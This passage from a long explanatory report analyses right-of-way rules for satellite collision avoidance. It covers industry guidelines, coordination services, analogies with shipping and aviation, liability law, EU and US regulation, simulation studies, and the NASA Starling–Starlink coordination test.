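| Two uncrewed spacecraft of different classes | The one with the greater ability to maneuver, with automated spacecraft ranked highest |
| Two minimally or two manually maneuverable spacecraft | One entering or leaving its mission orbit yields to one already in its mission orbit; otherwise the operators decide |
| Two automated spacecraft | Whichever the operators have agreed on in advance |
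| A crewed and an uncrewed spacecraft | The crewed one, unless the operators have another arrangement |
| Two crewed spacecraft | The operators decide |

Operators can agree to override any of these defaults. The document's endorsers include Iridium, Planet, SES and Intelsat. SpaceX, which has the largest fleet, is not on the list, and neither are two of its main rivals, OneWeb and Amazon.

The coalition's rules would have settled the encounter between OneWeb-0178 and Starlink-1546 in April 2021, two years before they were published. Starlink-1546 had automated avoidance, while OneWeb's staff planned their satellite's maneuver, so under the rules the Starlink satellite should have moved. OneWeb-0178 was still climbing to its working orbit, but the rule about satellites changing orbit applies only between satellites of the same class. OneWeb could have held course from the start, and the engineers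 would not have needed two telephone calls to decide who should act.

OneWeb and SpaceX might still have disagreed about whether anyone had to act. The coalition recommends planning an avoidance maneuver when the collision probability exceeds 1 in 10,000. OneWeb's estimate was far above that threshold and SpaceX's was below it, so OneWeb could have waited for SpaceX to maneuver while SpaceX believed it had no duty to. They would have agreed that SpaceX should act only if SpaceX applied its own, stricter threshold.

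Suppose a Starlink satellite meets one from Amazon Leo, whose collision avoidance is also automated. Under the coalition's rules, the two companies follow an agreement made in advance. If they have none, neither satellite has right of way, so both may dodge, and their burns may cancel each other out. This is true even if the Amazon satellite is climbing and the Starlink satellite is at its working altitude, because the coalition did not extend the tie-breaker that makes a climbing satellite yield to cases where both satellites are automated.

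The coalition has thus left right of way undecided for the pairing in which operators have the least time to talk. Its approach is reasonable for two companies, because a single agreement could cover all their future encounters. But a dozen automated fleets would need 66 agreements, one for each pair, which would be a burden. The coalition also asks operators of automated satellites to publish peer-reviewed descriptions of how their systems work. These would help another company predict a dodge, but they would not establish which satellite should move.

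Another weakness of the classes is that an operator whose software makes the final decision has to yield to one that keeps a person in the loop. If Amazon had an employee confirm every burn, its satellites would count as manually maneuverable and gain right of way over Starlink, even if the employee never refused one. Operators that want to save fuel therefore have a reason to keep a slower system, or at least to say they have one.

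### The exception for astronauts

The coalition's default is that a crewed spacecraft moves out of the way of an uncrewed one, because crews and their controllers often prefer to keep control of how they respond to a threat. Uncrewed satellites should stay well clear of crewed ones in general, but once both operators have recognized a high-risk conjunction, the uncrewed satellite should move only by agreement. Under the NASA agreement, for example, Starlink satellites evade even the space station.

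The rule for operators who cannot reach each other is less carefully drafted. An operator that has repeatedly failed to contact the other side should make an avoidance maneuver that satisfies the stricter of the two sides' risk limits, if it knows them. But if neither can reach the other, both should move under this rule. China's space station and Starlink-1095 apparently both moved in July 2021, though no rule required it. Having only the crewed spacecraft move when contact fails would preserve the default and avoid two maneuvers.

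### Declaring who will move

Satcat, an online service for satellite operators, has built a coordination protocol on the coalition's practices. Under Satcat's *Rules of the Road*, the service first assigns responsibility for each conjunction according to the two objects' ability to maneuver:

| Satcat's category | What it expects |
|---|---|
| Non-maneuverable | Stands down |
| Minimally maneuverable | May leave the maneuver to the other side unless assigned it |
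| Manually maneuverable | Coordinates, and moves if assigned |
| Automated | Carries out avoidance by itself |
| Crewed, or ability unknown | Coordinates with the other operator |

These assignments are advisory. Operators can declare what they actually intend to do by labeling the ephemeris they upload, and Satcat displays the declaration to the other operator in every conjunction the file affects. Neither operator has to be available when the other writes, which would have helped when ESA's messages about Aeolus went unread.

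The label ROUTINE means that the operator does not intend to change the satellite's orbit. If the operator leaves the label blank, Satcat shows its intention as undetermined. The uploaded path may be identical in both cases, with no burn in it. An operator that sees ROUTINE on the other satellite knows that avoiding the collision is up to its own, but if the label is blank, it has to guess whether the other satellite will move.

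ROUTINE is only a statement of intent. The operator can replace it by uploading another file, and both operators can declare ROUTINE for the same conjunction. If both do, they can at least see that neither plans to move and discuss it while there is time.

Another label, MAINTENANCE, covers burns that correct an orbit for reasons other than avoiding a collision. Satcat displays it as "I am intending to mitigate", the same words it uses for an avoidance maneuver. That could mislead an operator who doesn't check the new path, because a routine correction may leave the collision risk unchanged or increase it.

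Satcat lists automated satellites as "assumed to mitigate" because their operators are not expected to upload their intent. The operator of a manually controlled satellite can take this status to mean that it can probably hold course. If both satellites are automated, the same logic would give both of them the status, and each operator would see that the other is supposed to move. A person who trusted the display might leave their satellite on course, while software that ignored it would still maneuver. The status also fits poorly with cases like the one involving OneWeb in 2021, when SpaceX had switched off a satellite's automatic avoidance so that OneWeb could maneuver around it.

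In Starlink's *Best Practices*, SpaceX similarly asks operators to include upcoming maneuvers in their ephemerides and to publish their contact details and whether each satellite can maneuver. Two automated fleets also need a way for one to accept responsibility for maneuvering and for the other to see that it has accepted. NASA and SpaceX have since tested a system in orbit in which one side voluntarily claims that responsibility.

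### How ships and aircraft break ties

The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, adopted in 1972, also give the right of way to the less maneuverable party. A powered vessel must generally keep clear of a sailing vessel, a vessel engaged in fishing or one that has lost the ability to steer. The regulations also cover two powered vessels on crossing courses, which correspond to the coalition's pair of automated satellites. The vessel that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must give way, and should do so early and by a wide margin. The other, called the stand-on vessel, must keep its course and speed.

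The stand-on vessel may maneuver once it becomes clear that the give-way vessel is not taking proper action. When the two are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone, the stand-on vessel must help. The NASA agreement acknowledges that NASA may sometimes have to move, but it has no comparable rule for when NASA should stop waiting for a Starlink satellite to act.

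The starboard test could work for many satellites. Seen from above, when two satellites approach a crossing point, exactly one has the other on its right. Both operators can tell which one from the directions of the two orbits, and small tracking errors will rarely change the answer. The test would also divide the burns roughly evenly between two fleets in similar orbits, because a satellite that has the other on its left when heading northeast will usually have it on its right when heading southeast. The test would fail for orbits that are nearly parallel or meet almost head-on, so those would need another tie-breaker, such as the catalog number.

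Airliners carry the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which settles right of way automatically in the last minute before a possible collision. It queries the other aircraft's transponder, estimates when the two will be closest, and tells the pilots to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the first unit to choose a direction sends a message that restricts the other to the opposite one. Occasionally both units choose the same direction at almost the same moment, and the one on the aircraft with the higher transponder address then reverses its choice. Like a satellite's catalog number, the address is arbitrary but unique, and both units can read it.

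TCAS directs both aircraft to maneuver in complementary directions, while the ship regulations usually require one vessel to move and the other to hold course. Satellites could use either method. They have hours to exchange plans through ground systems, so they do not need a direct radio link to each other. Aviation authorities require large airliners to carry compatible units, but satellites have no common standard, and each company designs its own fleet's software.

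A good tie-breaker also fails if one party follows instructions from another source. In July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. TCAS had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew obeyed an air traffic controller who told them to descend, so both aircraft descended. Satellite operators could face the same problem if onboard software followed one right-of-way rule while a government service recommended another.

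### Other criteria and the case for leaving the choice to operators

The coalition's rule that a satellite changing orbit yields to one on station is usually easy to apply, because operators can tell from public data which satellite is in its working orbit. The satellite on station is also easier to predict, and so easier to avoid, while the one in transit may be able to dodge by changing the timing of a burn it had already planned. But the rule is harder on satellites at the end of their lives, which may be short of fuel when they leave their working orbits. It also doesn't cover cases where both satellites are in transit.

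The latest text of the proposed EU Space Act (Council of the European Union, 2026) lists more criteria as topics for future technical standards on avoidance maneuvers: the protection of crewed vehicles, membership of a constellation, the capacity to maneuver, the satellite's condition and age, the shape of its orbit, and the importance, phase and type of its mission. Operators can look up the age and orbit of each other's satellites but can't easily check their fuel or equipment, and each has a reason to call its own mission critical. If a standard used all six criteria without ranking them, two honest operators could disagree about which satellite should move. Researchers have simulated simpler rules based on mass or ownership.

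In a paper on orbital safety, Eutelsat (2026), the parent company of OneWeb, argues against fixed rules because satellite technology changes faster than regulators can write suitable ones. It says that guidelines which set goals usually work better, and warns of an "unmanageable patchwork" if countries adopt conflicting requirements. Conflicting right-of-way rules could be worse than none. If one country told its operators to yield to older satellites and another told its operators to yield to larger ones, two law-abiding operators could both move or both hold course.

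Operators may also know things that no rule accounts for, such as that a burn would be a far greater burden for one satellite than for the other. After the Aeolus incident, Steph Earle argued on the same grounds for leaving the decision to operators. The argument is weakest when nobody answers the phone or the satellites act too quickly for a call. A default that operators can override by agreement keeps most of the benefit of negotiation and gives them a rule to follow when negotiation fails. The coalition's rules take this form, except in the pairings where the default is to negotiate.

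### Who pays after a collision

No treaty specifies which satellite must yield. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires governments to supervise their companies' activities in space and to have "due regard" for other countries' interests. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a country that launches an object, arranges its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it must pay for any harm the object does on the ground, even if nobody was careless. That country is liable for damage to another country's satellite in orbit only if the damage was its fault or the fault of people for whom it is responsible.

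The convention does not define fault, and without a right-of-way rule, fault can be hard to prove. If two satellites collide because neither moved, each operator can argue that the other should have, and if they collide because both moved, each can say it was trying to prevent the collision. A voluntary rule might help prove fault, because a government could argue that a careful operator would have followed it. That argument would be stronger against an operator that had endorsed the rule than against SpaceX, which has not endorsed the coalition's rule.

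The Liability Convention excludes damage that a country's space object does to that country's own nationals, so a collision between satellites of SpaceX and Amazon would probably end up in an American court. For claims between countries, governments bring the claims, and if diplomacy fails, a claims commission's decision is binding only if they have agreed that it should be. The convention therefore gives operators a weak incentive to agree in advance on who yields.

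Fear of liability can discourage coordination, because an operator that publishes a path and then departs from it has created evidence against itself. The coalition urges its members to work with regulators to reduce the legal risk of sharing safety information in good faith. The NASA agreement addresses this risk by stating that it creates no claims beyond those under existing law.

### What Europe and the United States are preparing

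The EU Space Act would come closest to a binding rule. The European Commission proposed it in June 2025, and the text of March 30, 2026, sets out a procedure for conjunctions between two satellites that can both maneuver. The operators first try to agree on a strategy, with the help of the EU's collision-avoidance service. If they cannot agree within a reasonable time, the service recommends one. Any maneuver should protect crewed vehicles, lower the collision risk to at most a tenth of the alert threshold, and avoid creating unreasonable new risks.

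eh.at's *Sustainability in Orbit*, a law firm's analysis, describes this procedure as in effect the first binding "rules of the road" for orbit under EU law. That is true of some parts. EU operators would have to subscribe to the service, report planned changes that affect collision risk, and try to reach an agreement. But on the central question of who moves, the service only recommends, and it would rely on standards that nobody has yet written.

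The procedure is even weaker when one operator has not registered with the service, because the service then has to find and contact that operator. If it can't, it recommends a strategy to the EU operator alone. In practice, the EU operator would then probably move, so an operator that never answers would again tend to get right of way. The firm also considers this dependence on contact fragile.

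The act could reduce the number of conflicts in other ways. Operators of 100 or more satellites would have to avoid orbits that bring frequent encounters with other objects, estimate how many avoidance maneuvers their satellites will make, and show that the satellites carry enough propellant. All EU operators would need systems that can produce daily forecasts that include planned maneuvers. Daily forecasts would suit NASA better than Starlink, whose software revises its plans throughout the day.

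The act is not yet law. In May 2026, member states thought the text was moving in the right direction but still had questions about its scope, military and civilian uses, and the division of responsibilities, according to the US Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)*. In November, the European Parliament's industry committee approved its own version by 72 votes to 1 and backed opening negotiations with the member states, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* (2026). The committee also wants stricter conditions for deciding that another country's rules are comparable to the EU's, a decision that would let that country's operators into the European market. Controlling access to its market may give the EU more influence over foreign operators than a collision-avoidance service they are free to ignore.

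The United States also has no rule on which satellite yields. The Federal Communications Commission's 2020 debris rules required license applicants to certify that they would assess conjunction warnings and reduce the risk if necessary, for example by contacting the other operator. Two American companies could both comply and still make burns that canceled out. CircleID's *Who Should Regulate Space?* reports that Congress has challenged the commission's authority over satellite safety, leaving a gap in federal oversight. Swope (2026), in *Does the Space Commerce Certification Create or Reduce Red Tape?*, warns that a new certification for space missions, meant to simplify American regulation, may complicate it.

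TraCSS, the Office of Space Commerce's traffic coordination system, can warn both operators but has no power to decide which of them must give way, so it would not fill the gap even if it left the pilot stage. Jewett reported in August 2026 that uncertainty about its budget was keeping the system in pilot mode.

### Whether operators keep their promises

A written rule is poor evidence of what operators do. The coalition's endorsers promise to "promote and strive to implement" its practices, but the document does not require them to report how often they follow the right-of-way table. Satcat's assignments are advisory. The NASA agreement obliges both sides to help investigate close calls, but it does not call for a public count of the conjunctions in which each side kept its role. SpaceX's figure of fewer than 20 moves by other operators excludes moves under standing agreements, so it does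 not show how often operators follow those agreements.

To check compliance, an outsider would need records of individual conjunctions that show which satellite had to move under the rule, what path the other satellite's operator had published, and whether that satellite stayed on it. A safe pass doesn't show that the rule was followed, because most conjunctions end safely even if neither satellite maneuvers.

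The agreement is more likely to have changed what NASA does than what Starlink satellites do. Starlink satellites also maneuver to avoid Chinese satellites thousands of times a year without any known agreement, so even a perfect record of yielding to NASA would not prove that the agreement was the cause. Without the agreement, a cautious NASA team might have moved its spacecraft as well. The best test of the agreement's effect would therefore be how often NASA spacecraft stayed on their published paths when the collision risk exceeded their own limits for a burn.

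## Simulations of right-of-way rules and of information sharing

Operators publish too little data to show whether a right-of-way rule changes how their satellites behave. Researchers can instead simulate a year with every satellite following one rule, then repeat the same year under another. But most simulations so far assume that operators cooperate, so they are better for comparing the burdens that rules place on operators than for predicting collisions.

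### One year under five rules

Borowitz, Gunter and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management*, using software built at Georgia Tech. They loaded the public orbits of 5,824 working satellites in low orbit as of January 2023, left out debris, and simulated one year. The software issued a warning 72 hours before any close approach with a collision probability above 1 in 100,000. One of the two satellites maneuvered 24 hours before the closest approach to create a 10-kilometer gap, then later returned to its usual orbit. The researchers ignored close approaches between satellites in the same large fleet, since a regulator is unlikely to care which of two Starlink satellites moves.

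| Who moves | University | Civil government | Military | Commercial | All maneuvers | Total velocity change (km/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The heavier satellite | 0 | 849 | 306 | 8,592 | 9,747 | 22.6 |
| The lighter satellite | 207 | 1,122 | 364 | 8,023 | 9,716 | 26.6 |
| Military first, then civil, university, commercial | 17 | 788 | 576 | 8,153 | 9,534 | 21.5 |
| Commercial first, then university, civil, military | 10 | 144 | 15 | 9,999 | 10,168 | 25.9 |
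| The American satellite | 205 | 1,178 | 389 | 8,033 | 9,805 | 26.8 |

If a rule doesn't distinguish between the two satellites, for example because companies own both, the one with the lower catalog number (usually the older one) moves.

Companies make most of the maneuvers under every rule because they own 86.3% of the satellites. Their share reaches 98.3% under the commercial-first rule, because a company must move whenever at least one of the two satellites is commercial. If satellites met at random, about 1.9% of conjunctions would involve no commercial satellite, close to the 1.7% in the simulation.

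By the same reasoning, about three quarters of conjunctions would be between two commercial satellites. An owner-type rule can't decide which of them moves, so the catalog number breaks the tie, and under "commercial first" the older satellite moves in most cases. Mass distinguishes satellites better. Starlink satellites cluster at 260 kilograms and OneWeb's at 148, but outside the large fleets Borowitz and colleagues found only 122 cases of satellites with exactly the same mass.

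They suggest that the lighter-satellite and American-satellite rules are arguably the fairest, because each type of owner's share of the maneuvers comes closest to its share of the satellites. Their figures don't really support this. Civil government agencies own 6.8% of the satellites but make 11.5% of the maneuvers if the lighter satellite moves, compared with 8.7% if the heavier one does. The heavier-satellite rule is also closer for companies, but it does worse for universities, which never move under it, and slightly worse for the military. The lighter-satellite rule has a stronger case when the maneuvers are compared across individual satellites. It spreads them more evenly, whereas under the heavier-satellite rule a group of Starlink satellites with neighboring catalog numbers makes a great many of them. Some satellites maneuvered more than 40 times in the year.

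The military-first figures need some caution. The simulation recorded 9,534 maneuvers for 9,393 conjunctions, although only one satellite should have moved each time. Civil government satellites also moved surprisingly rarely. They moved 1,122 times as the lighter satellite and 849 times as the heavier one, so they must have taken part in roughly 1,900 conjunctions a year. Under the military-first rule they should have moved in nearly all of them, but they moved only 788 times. (The researchers' description of both owner-type rules also ranks companies and universities in a different order from their results. The table here follows the results.)

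### Why more velocity change can take less fuel

The two mass rules led to almost the same number of maneuvers. Making the lighter satellite move required 26.6 kilometers per second of velocity change in total, compared with 22.6 for the heavier one, yet Borowitz and colleagues found that it used less fuel. For a small burn, the propellant a satellite uses is approximately

Δm ≈ m · Δv / (g · Iₛₚ)

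where m is the satellite's mass, Δv is its change in velocity, g is 9.81 meters per second squared, and Iₛₚ is the specific impulse, a measure of how much push an engine gets from each kilogram of propellant. The researchers assumed a specific impulse of 200 seconds for conventional thrusters, which fire in short bursts. For the low-thrust engines common in large fleets, which push gently for a long time, they assumed 5,000 seconds. For the same mass and velocity change, a low-thrust engine therefore uses a twenty-fifth as much propellant.

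When the heavier satellite had to move, commercial satellites changed velocity by an average of 2.6 meters per second per maneuver, and government satellites by only 0.12. A 260-kilogram satellite with a low-thrust engine would use about 14 grams of propellant to change velocity by 2.6 meters per second, while a one-tonne satellite with a conventional thruster would use about 60 grams to change it by 0.12. Adding up velocity changes across different satellites is therefore a poor way to compare rules. Borowitz and colleagues found that older spacecraft with conventional thrusters used most of the extra fuel under the heavier-satellite rule.

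That explains the lower fuel use but not the higher velocity change. None of the extra velocity change comes from commercial satellites, whose total was slightly lower under the lighter-satellite rule (22.0 kilometers per second, compared with 22.5). The total for university and government satellites was 0.14 kilometers per second under the heavier-satellite rule and 4.63 under the lighter-satellite rule, though their maneuvers increased by less than half, from 1,155 to 1,693. The researchers attribute differences of this kind to low-thrust engines, which they say need about 20% more velocity change, but that is far too little to explain a thirtyfold increase.

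The averages suggest another cause. Under the lighter-satellite and American-satellite rules, every type of owner averages about 2.7 meters per second per maneuver, as if those two simulations had given all satellites low-thrust engines. If they did, the gap between 22.6 and 26.6 comes mostly from that difference in settings and shows little about the rules.

The fuel result would probably hold despite this problem. A government satellite with a low-thrust engine would change its velocity about 22 times as much but use its propellant 25 times as efficiently, so an average maneuver would take about 0.06 grams of propellant per kilogram of satellite with either engine. Most of the difference in fuel would then come from mass, which is the reason for preferring to move the lighter satellite.

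### What operators would need to know

The one-year simulation assumes that every satellite can maneuver, that every operator obeys the rule, and that both operators know the facts the rule depends on. The first assumption is false for many university satellites, which often carry no thrusters because of cost and safety. The lighter-satellite rule assigned universities 207 maneuvers, and some of their satellites could not have carried them out.

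Borowitz and colleagues found reason to doubt the third assumption when they assembled their own data. They combined the Space Force's catalog with databases from the Union of Concerned Scientists and the European Space Agency, and found that the sources sometimes disagreed about a satellite's mass, owner type or country. They filled in missing entries from organizations' websites and news articles, producing a single spreadsheet that every simulated operator could rely on.

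Real operators have no such spreadsheet. If two of them used different databases, each could conclude that the other's satellite was lighter, and both would stay on course. Owner type can be ambiguous too, because some satellites serve both military and civilian users, and some have several owners. A rule based on a satellite's value might make more sense than one based on mass, but the researchers expect gathering the data to be a serious obstacle.

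Exactly one satellite moves under every rule, so the simulation cannot show which rule is safest. The researchers also simulated a year without maneuvers, which produced 11,811 conjunctions, somewhat more than under any of the rules, because satellites on crossing orbits kept meeting. Their risk categories imply about 0.3 to 3 expected collisions in that year. Any of the five rules would remove almost all of that risk if everyone followed it.

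### When some operators do not comply

In their other 2024 paper, on compliance, Borowitz and colleagues allowed operators to ignore the rules. They simulated one month of a future with 67,626 objects, most of them in Starlink, Amazon's network, OneWeb, the planned Astra network and China's Guowang. They tested three rules. Under the first, from the Space Safety Coalition, the more maneuverable satellite moves. Under the second, both satellites maneuver in directions set by their relative positions. Typically the higher one speeds up and climbs, while the lower one slows down and descends. The third splits a single maneuver equally between the two satellites.

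About 95% of the simulated objects had automated collision avoidance. When two automated satellites meet, the coalition only asks their operators to agree in advance, so the researchers added a tie-breaker: the satellite with the higher catalog number moves. They had given Guowang the highest numbers, so its satellites made more than half of all the maneuvers. In the one-year study, the satellite with the lower number moved instead.

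In another run, Guowang's satellites never maneuvered, and other operators made most of the maneuvers instead. When every operator complied, Guowang had 746 conjunctions in the month with Amazon's satellites, 287 with Starlink and 345 with satellites outside the large fleets. When Guowang stopped complying, each group's maneuvers rose by roughly those numbers. Guowang avoided nearly 1,400 maneuvers, while the expected number of collisions in the month rose only from almost zero to 0.018, mostly because of a single conjunction. An operator that cared only about its own fuel would therefore have a reason not to comply. When only American operators complied, 219 conjunctions passed without a maneuver, and the expected number of collisions rose to one or two a year.

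The researchers also made satellites ignore the rules at random. With 75% compliance, the shared and geometric rules led to four or five expected collisions a year. With 50% compliance, they led to between eight and eleven, while the coalition's rule led to only 0.55, or about one every two years.

Much of this difference comes from what the researchers assumed would happen after a satellite failed to move. Under the coalition's rule, the other satellite always moved instead if it could, so two steerable satellites never both held course. The remaining risk came from encounters with objects that could not steer. Under the shared and geometric rules, if one satellite failed to move, neither moved. That assumption is too pessimistic for the shared rule, because the satellite that complied would still open about half of the intended 25-kilometer gap by making its half of the maneuver.

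Real operators probably fall between these extremes. The second satellite can take over only if its operator learns in time that the first has not moved. The simulation assumes the operator always does, but in 2021 OneWeb could not wait to see whether SpaceX would move, because OneWeb's decision deadline came before SpaceX's. If the second operator found out in time in only half of the cases, the coalition's rule could lead to several expected collisions a year at 50% compliance. The study also leaves out the opposite mistake, in which both satellites move when only one should and their burns cancel.

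### How often operators need to exchange information

Kim and colleagues simulated individual conjunctions to find out how much two operators need to tell each other. Their model covers the 24 hours before closest approach. Every two hours, and at some other times when ground contact is available, each satellite can wait or change its speed by 0.5 meters per second, forward or backward along its orbit. It can later make an opposite burn to stop drifting away from its normal path.

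Before the 24 hours begin, a computer searches for the pair of instruction sets, one for each satellite, with the best expected score. Each set specifies what its satellite should do at every decision point, depending on its own earlier burns and the information it has about the predicted distance between the two. A pass within one kilometer, which the model counts as a collision, carries a penalty of 10,000 points, and the penalty shrinks to zero at five kilometers. Each burn subtracts two points. Pushing the satellites more than five kilometers apart along the orbit also lowers the score, because they will later have to return to their places. The best result is therefore a pass at about five kilometers with as few burns as possible.

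The researchers compared three ways of sharing information. With continuous sharing, both satellites receive the latest predicted separation at every decision point. With intermittent sharing, they receive it only after both have been in contact with one of six ground stations. In the third arrangement, the satellites start with the same prediction and the jointly computed instructions but exchange nothing afterward. The researchers tested each arrangement on 52 conjunctions, with 200 simulated runs per conjunction.

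| Sharing after the common plan | Runs with a final miss distance of 4 to 7 km | Average miss distance | Average number of exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 60% | 6.95 km | 27.2 |
| Intermittent | 61% | 6.95 km | 19.4 |
| None | 28% | 7.94 km | 0 |

Intermittent sharing achieved the same average score as continuous sharing with 28.5% fewer exchanges. None of the runs in the table ended within one kilometer, so sharing reduced wasted movement but did not prevent any collisions. Even a perfect planner would have left some runs outside the desired range, because the researchers included conjunctions with a predicted miss of 10 kilometers to check that the satellites did not move unnecessarily.

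For comparison, they tested rules of thumb that each satellite followed independently. Under one rule, a satellite burned if the predicted miss distance fell below a threshold. Under another, it burned seven hours before closest approach regardless of the forecast. Under a third, each satellite chose the burn that best suited itself, given various assumptions about the other. Only 17% to 25% of these runs ended in the desired range. In many of the others, the satellites moved much farther apart than necessary.

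The gap between 28% and 60% probably overstates the benefit of communication between operators. In the simulation without sharing, neither satellite receives a new estimate of the separation for 24 hours. A real operator that never heard from the other operator could still get new conjunction data messages from a tracking service. Part of the gap therefore comes from newer tracking data, whoever provides it.

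The large fixed burn also makes precision harder than it would be in practice. A burn of 0.5 meters per second is fifty times the one-centimeter-per-second burn in the earlier examples, and shifts a satellite 10 to 130 kilometers by the time of closest approach. To finish within the desired range, the satellites often need a carefully timed second burn to stop the drift. An operator that could choose a smaller burn would depend less on a well-timed update.

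Kim and colleagues then tested which exchanges mattered most. In two example conjunctions, one nearly head-on and one at an angle, they removed exchanges one at a time and recalculated the instructions. They left an exchange out if the expected score stayed essentially the same as with continuous sharing. This eliminated the early exchanges and kept those around the time of the burns. The result makes sense, because an update is most useful when a satellite can still act on it and little will change afterward. But two examples are weak evidence, and the search is somewhat biased toward this result because, where possible, it starts with only the half of the exchanges closest to the burns.

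### Why the common plan matters

The satellites that share nothing are already well coordinated before the simulation starts, because one computer has written the instructions for both. It can assign one satellite to burn and the other to wait, or choose burns that don't cancel each other out. Each satellite can then rely on the other to follow its part, even if they never communicate again. The common plan serves as a convention in the game-theoretic sense, which rival operators don't have.

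It also gives both satellites the same objective. The score applies the same penalty to a burn whichever satellite makes it, but two companies would care which one did and would have to negotiate that choice. They might also disagree about how much a close pass or a displaced satellite matters. The 28% result therefore shows how well two satellites do when they have agreed on everything in advance and receive no updates. The independent rules of thumb are closer to the present situation, although they all use the same size of burn, and those that use the forecast aim for the same miss distance.

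The model also makes sharing information easier than it is in practice. In the model, both operators use the same ground stations, and once both satellites have been in contact, the new information reaches them without delay. A real screening service may take hours to process an ephemeris, and an operator may choose not to send one. Kim and colleagues plan to model the delays.

### Satellites that learn to avoid one another

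Other researchers have trained simulated satellites through multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs act in the same environment and learn by trial and error which actions earn a reward. *Satellite Navigation and Coordination with Limited Information Sharing* (Dolan, Nayak and Balakrishnan, 2022) applies this method to satellites that each had to reach a destination without hitting one another or nearby debris. Each satellite could observe only objects within a certain distance.

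The researchers trained the system with three satellites and tested it with ten. All ten reached their destinations in 96% of the trials, but collisions rose from 0.36 to 1.41 per satellite in each trial of about an hour. These numbers don't represent real orbits, because the researchers put all the satellites and three pieces of debris into a square two kilometers wide. The rewards also affected the results. A satellite lost five points for a collision, the same number it gained for reaching its destination, whereas Kim's model penalizes a collision 5,000 times as much as a burn.

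To measure the value of sharing intentions, Dolan and colleagues changed one satellite's destination halfway through each trial. In some trials its neighbors learned the new destination, and in others they saw only its position and velocity. With sharing, all the satellites reached their destinations more often, in the best cases more than twice as often, but the median number of collisions stayed the same. Sharing helped little when the new destination was close to the old one, because the neighbors could roughly guess it. It also helped less when the new destination was very far away, perhaps because a large unexpected move tends to take a satellite out of the others' way.

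All the satellites again shared one objective, because they were trained to increase the sum of their rewards. This encourages a satellite to accept a delay when doing so saves another satellite a longer delay. A company training only its own fleet would have no direct reason to teach it to accept delays for other companies' satellites.

### Operators with separate objectives

Dolan later turned to operators that do not share an objective. In 2023, she and three colleagues presented a conference paper, *Satellite Collision Avoidance Using Game-Theoretic Frameworks*. Her doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Leveraging Information Sharing for Satellite Navigation and Coordination* (Dolan, 2025), uses a game-theoretic model of operators in competitive settings to work out strategies for whether and when to maneuver. The thesis also studies satellites that learn while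 receiving messages at different times, which is closer to real ground contact than an update that reaches all of them at once.

*Rules of the Road Applied to Collision Avoidance Autonomy* (Ramos, 2024) describes a system from the technology company GMV, part of a project for the European Space Agency. The system first applies fixed rules that compare unambiguous facts about the two satellites to decide which has right of way. Rules of this kind settle 70% to 90% of conjunctions between active satellites, and the operators' software negotiates the rest.

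In the negotiation, each operator assigns its own weights to factors such as fuel use, remaining lifetime and deviation from the planned orbit. The software scores each possible solution by adding up the weighted factors. Some simulated operators used selfish weights and others generous ones. Some made rigid proposals, such as insisting that the other satellite always move, while others looked for a solution with a low score. Flexible proposals succeeded more often than rigid ones, but operators that looked for a low score using generous weights had one of the lower success rates. More than 65% of negotiations ended in agreement after one round. If that rate held for all the cases the rules had left open, between about 4% and 10% of conjunctions would still need more rounds or another way to decide.

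This is closer to bargaining between rivals than a single shared score is, but the operators still need compatible software and a reason to use honest weights. A company could exaggerate the value of its fuel to make the other side move, just as it could announce a higher action threshold than it uses. Ramos reports how often the software reached agreement, but that does not show whether competing companies would accept the outcome.

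Biondi's *Analysis of strategies for active vs active collision avoidance*, a master's thesis behind the analysis of GMV's rules, explores another method, which splits the maneuver according to how much each satellite's size and orbital uncertainty contribute to the collision risk. An operator that tracked its satellites more precisely would be rewarded with smaller burns, but it could also save fuel by overstating its precision. OneWeb's ephemerides understated their uncertainty in 2021 even without this incentive, so a neutral party would need to check the figures.

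### Costs and safety

In all the simulations, coordination affects who makes the burns and how much movement is wasted. They provide much weaker evidence that it prevents collisions between satellites of independent operators. The one-year study assumes perfect obedience, and Kim's satellites follow a common plan. The compliance study lets operators break the rules, but whether the other satellite will step in is set in advance. A more demanding test would pair software from two companies that used different thresholds and tracking data, and would let either satellite miss its assigned burn without the other finding out before its own decision deadline.

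## The flight test between NASA's Starling and SpaceX's Starlink

NASA and SpaceX have tested in orbit a way for two self-steering fleets with different operators to settle which satellite moves. The test paired Starlink with Starling, a swarm of four NASA satellites that also plan their own maneuvers. Each Starling satellite is about the size of two stacked cereal boxes. Hejduk and colleagues had said that the Space Force's screening could not resolve conflicts between such fleets. The problem was well known, but they say nobody had been forced to solve it because no two such fleets had yet shared the same altitudes.

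Starling was paired with Starlink by accident, because NASA had booked it on a shared rocket bound for 550 kilometers, in the middle of Starlink. NASA negotiated a slightly higher orbit, which *Starling Swarm Technology Mission Status and Extended Mission* (Cannon, 2023) puts at about 575 kilometers. The Starling satellites still passed near Starlink satellites, but usually at collision probabilities too low for most operators to act on. NASA, SpaceX and several contractors began designing a solution in the summer of 2021, two years before Starling's launch.

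The two fleets' designs overlapped. Starling's steering software came from another company, Emergent Space Technologies, but for this experiment its engineers gave each satellite an onboard map of nearby objects, built from conjunction data messages by the same method Starlink uses.

### Three ways to submit a path

The 2023 design relies on a screening service on the ground that stores the latest ephemeris for every participating satellite. When an operator submits a new one, the service compares it with all the others and sends out any conjunction data messages in less than a minute. Because a satellite may be in contact with the ground only briefly, Newman and Hejduk want the whole exchange to fit into a single contact. The satellite would send down its plan, the operator would turn the plan into an ephemeris and submit it for screening, and the results would go back up to the satellite.

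Operators attach one of three labels to each ephemeris:

| Label | What the operator means | What the service does |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | I am exploring this path | Sends warnings to that operator only and keeps its old path on record |
| Candidate-definitive | I will fly this path if it creates no conjunction above my risk limit | Adopts the path if it passes; otherwise keeps the old one and warns only that operator |
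| Definitive | I intend to fly this path whatever the screening finds | Adopts the path and warns every operator affected |

An operator can also submit a ranked list of candidate-definitive paths, and the service adopts the highest-ranked one that passes. This suits operators with slow links to their satellites, who cannot keep revising a plan. The definitive label suits satellites that cannot steer and operators with fast links who would rather negotiate directly.

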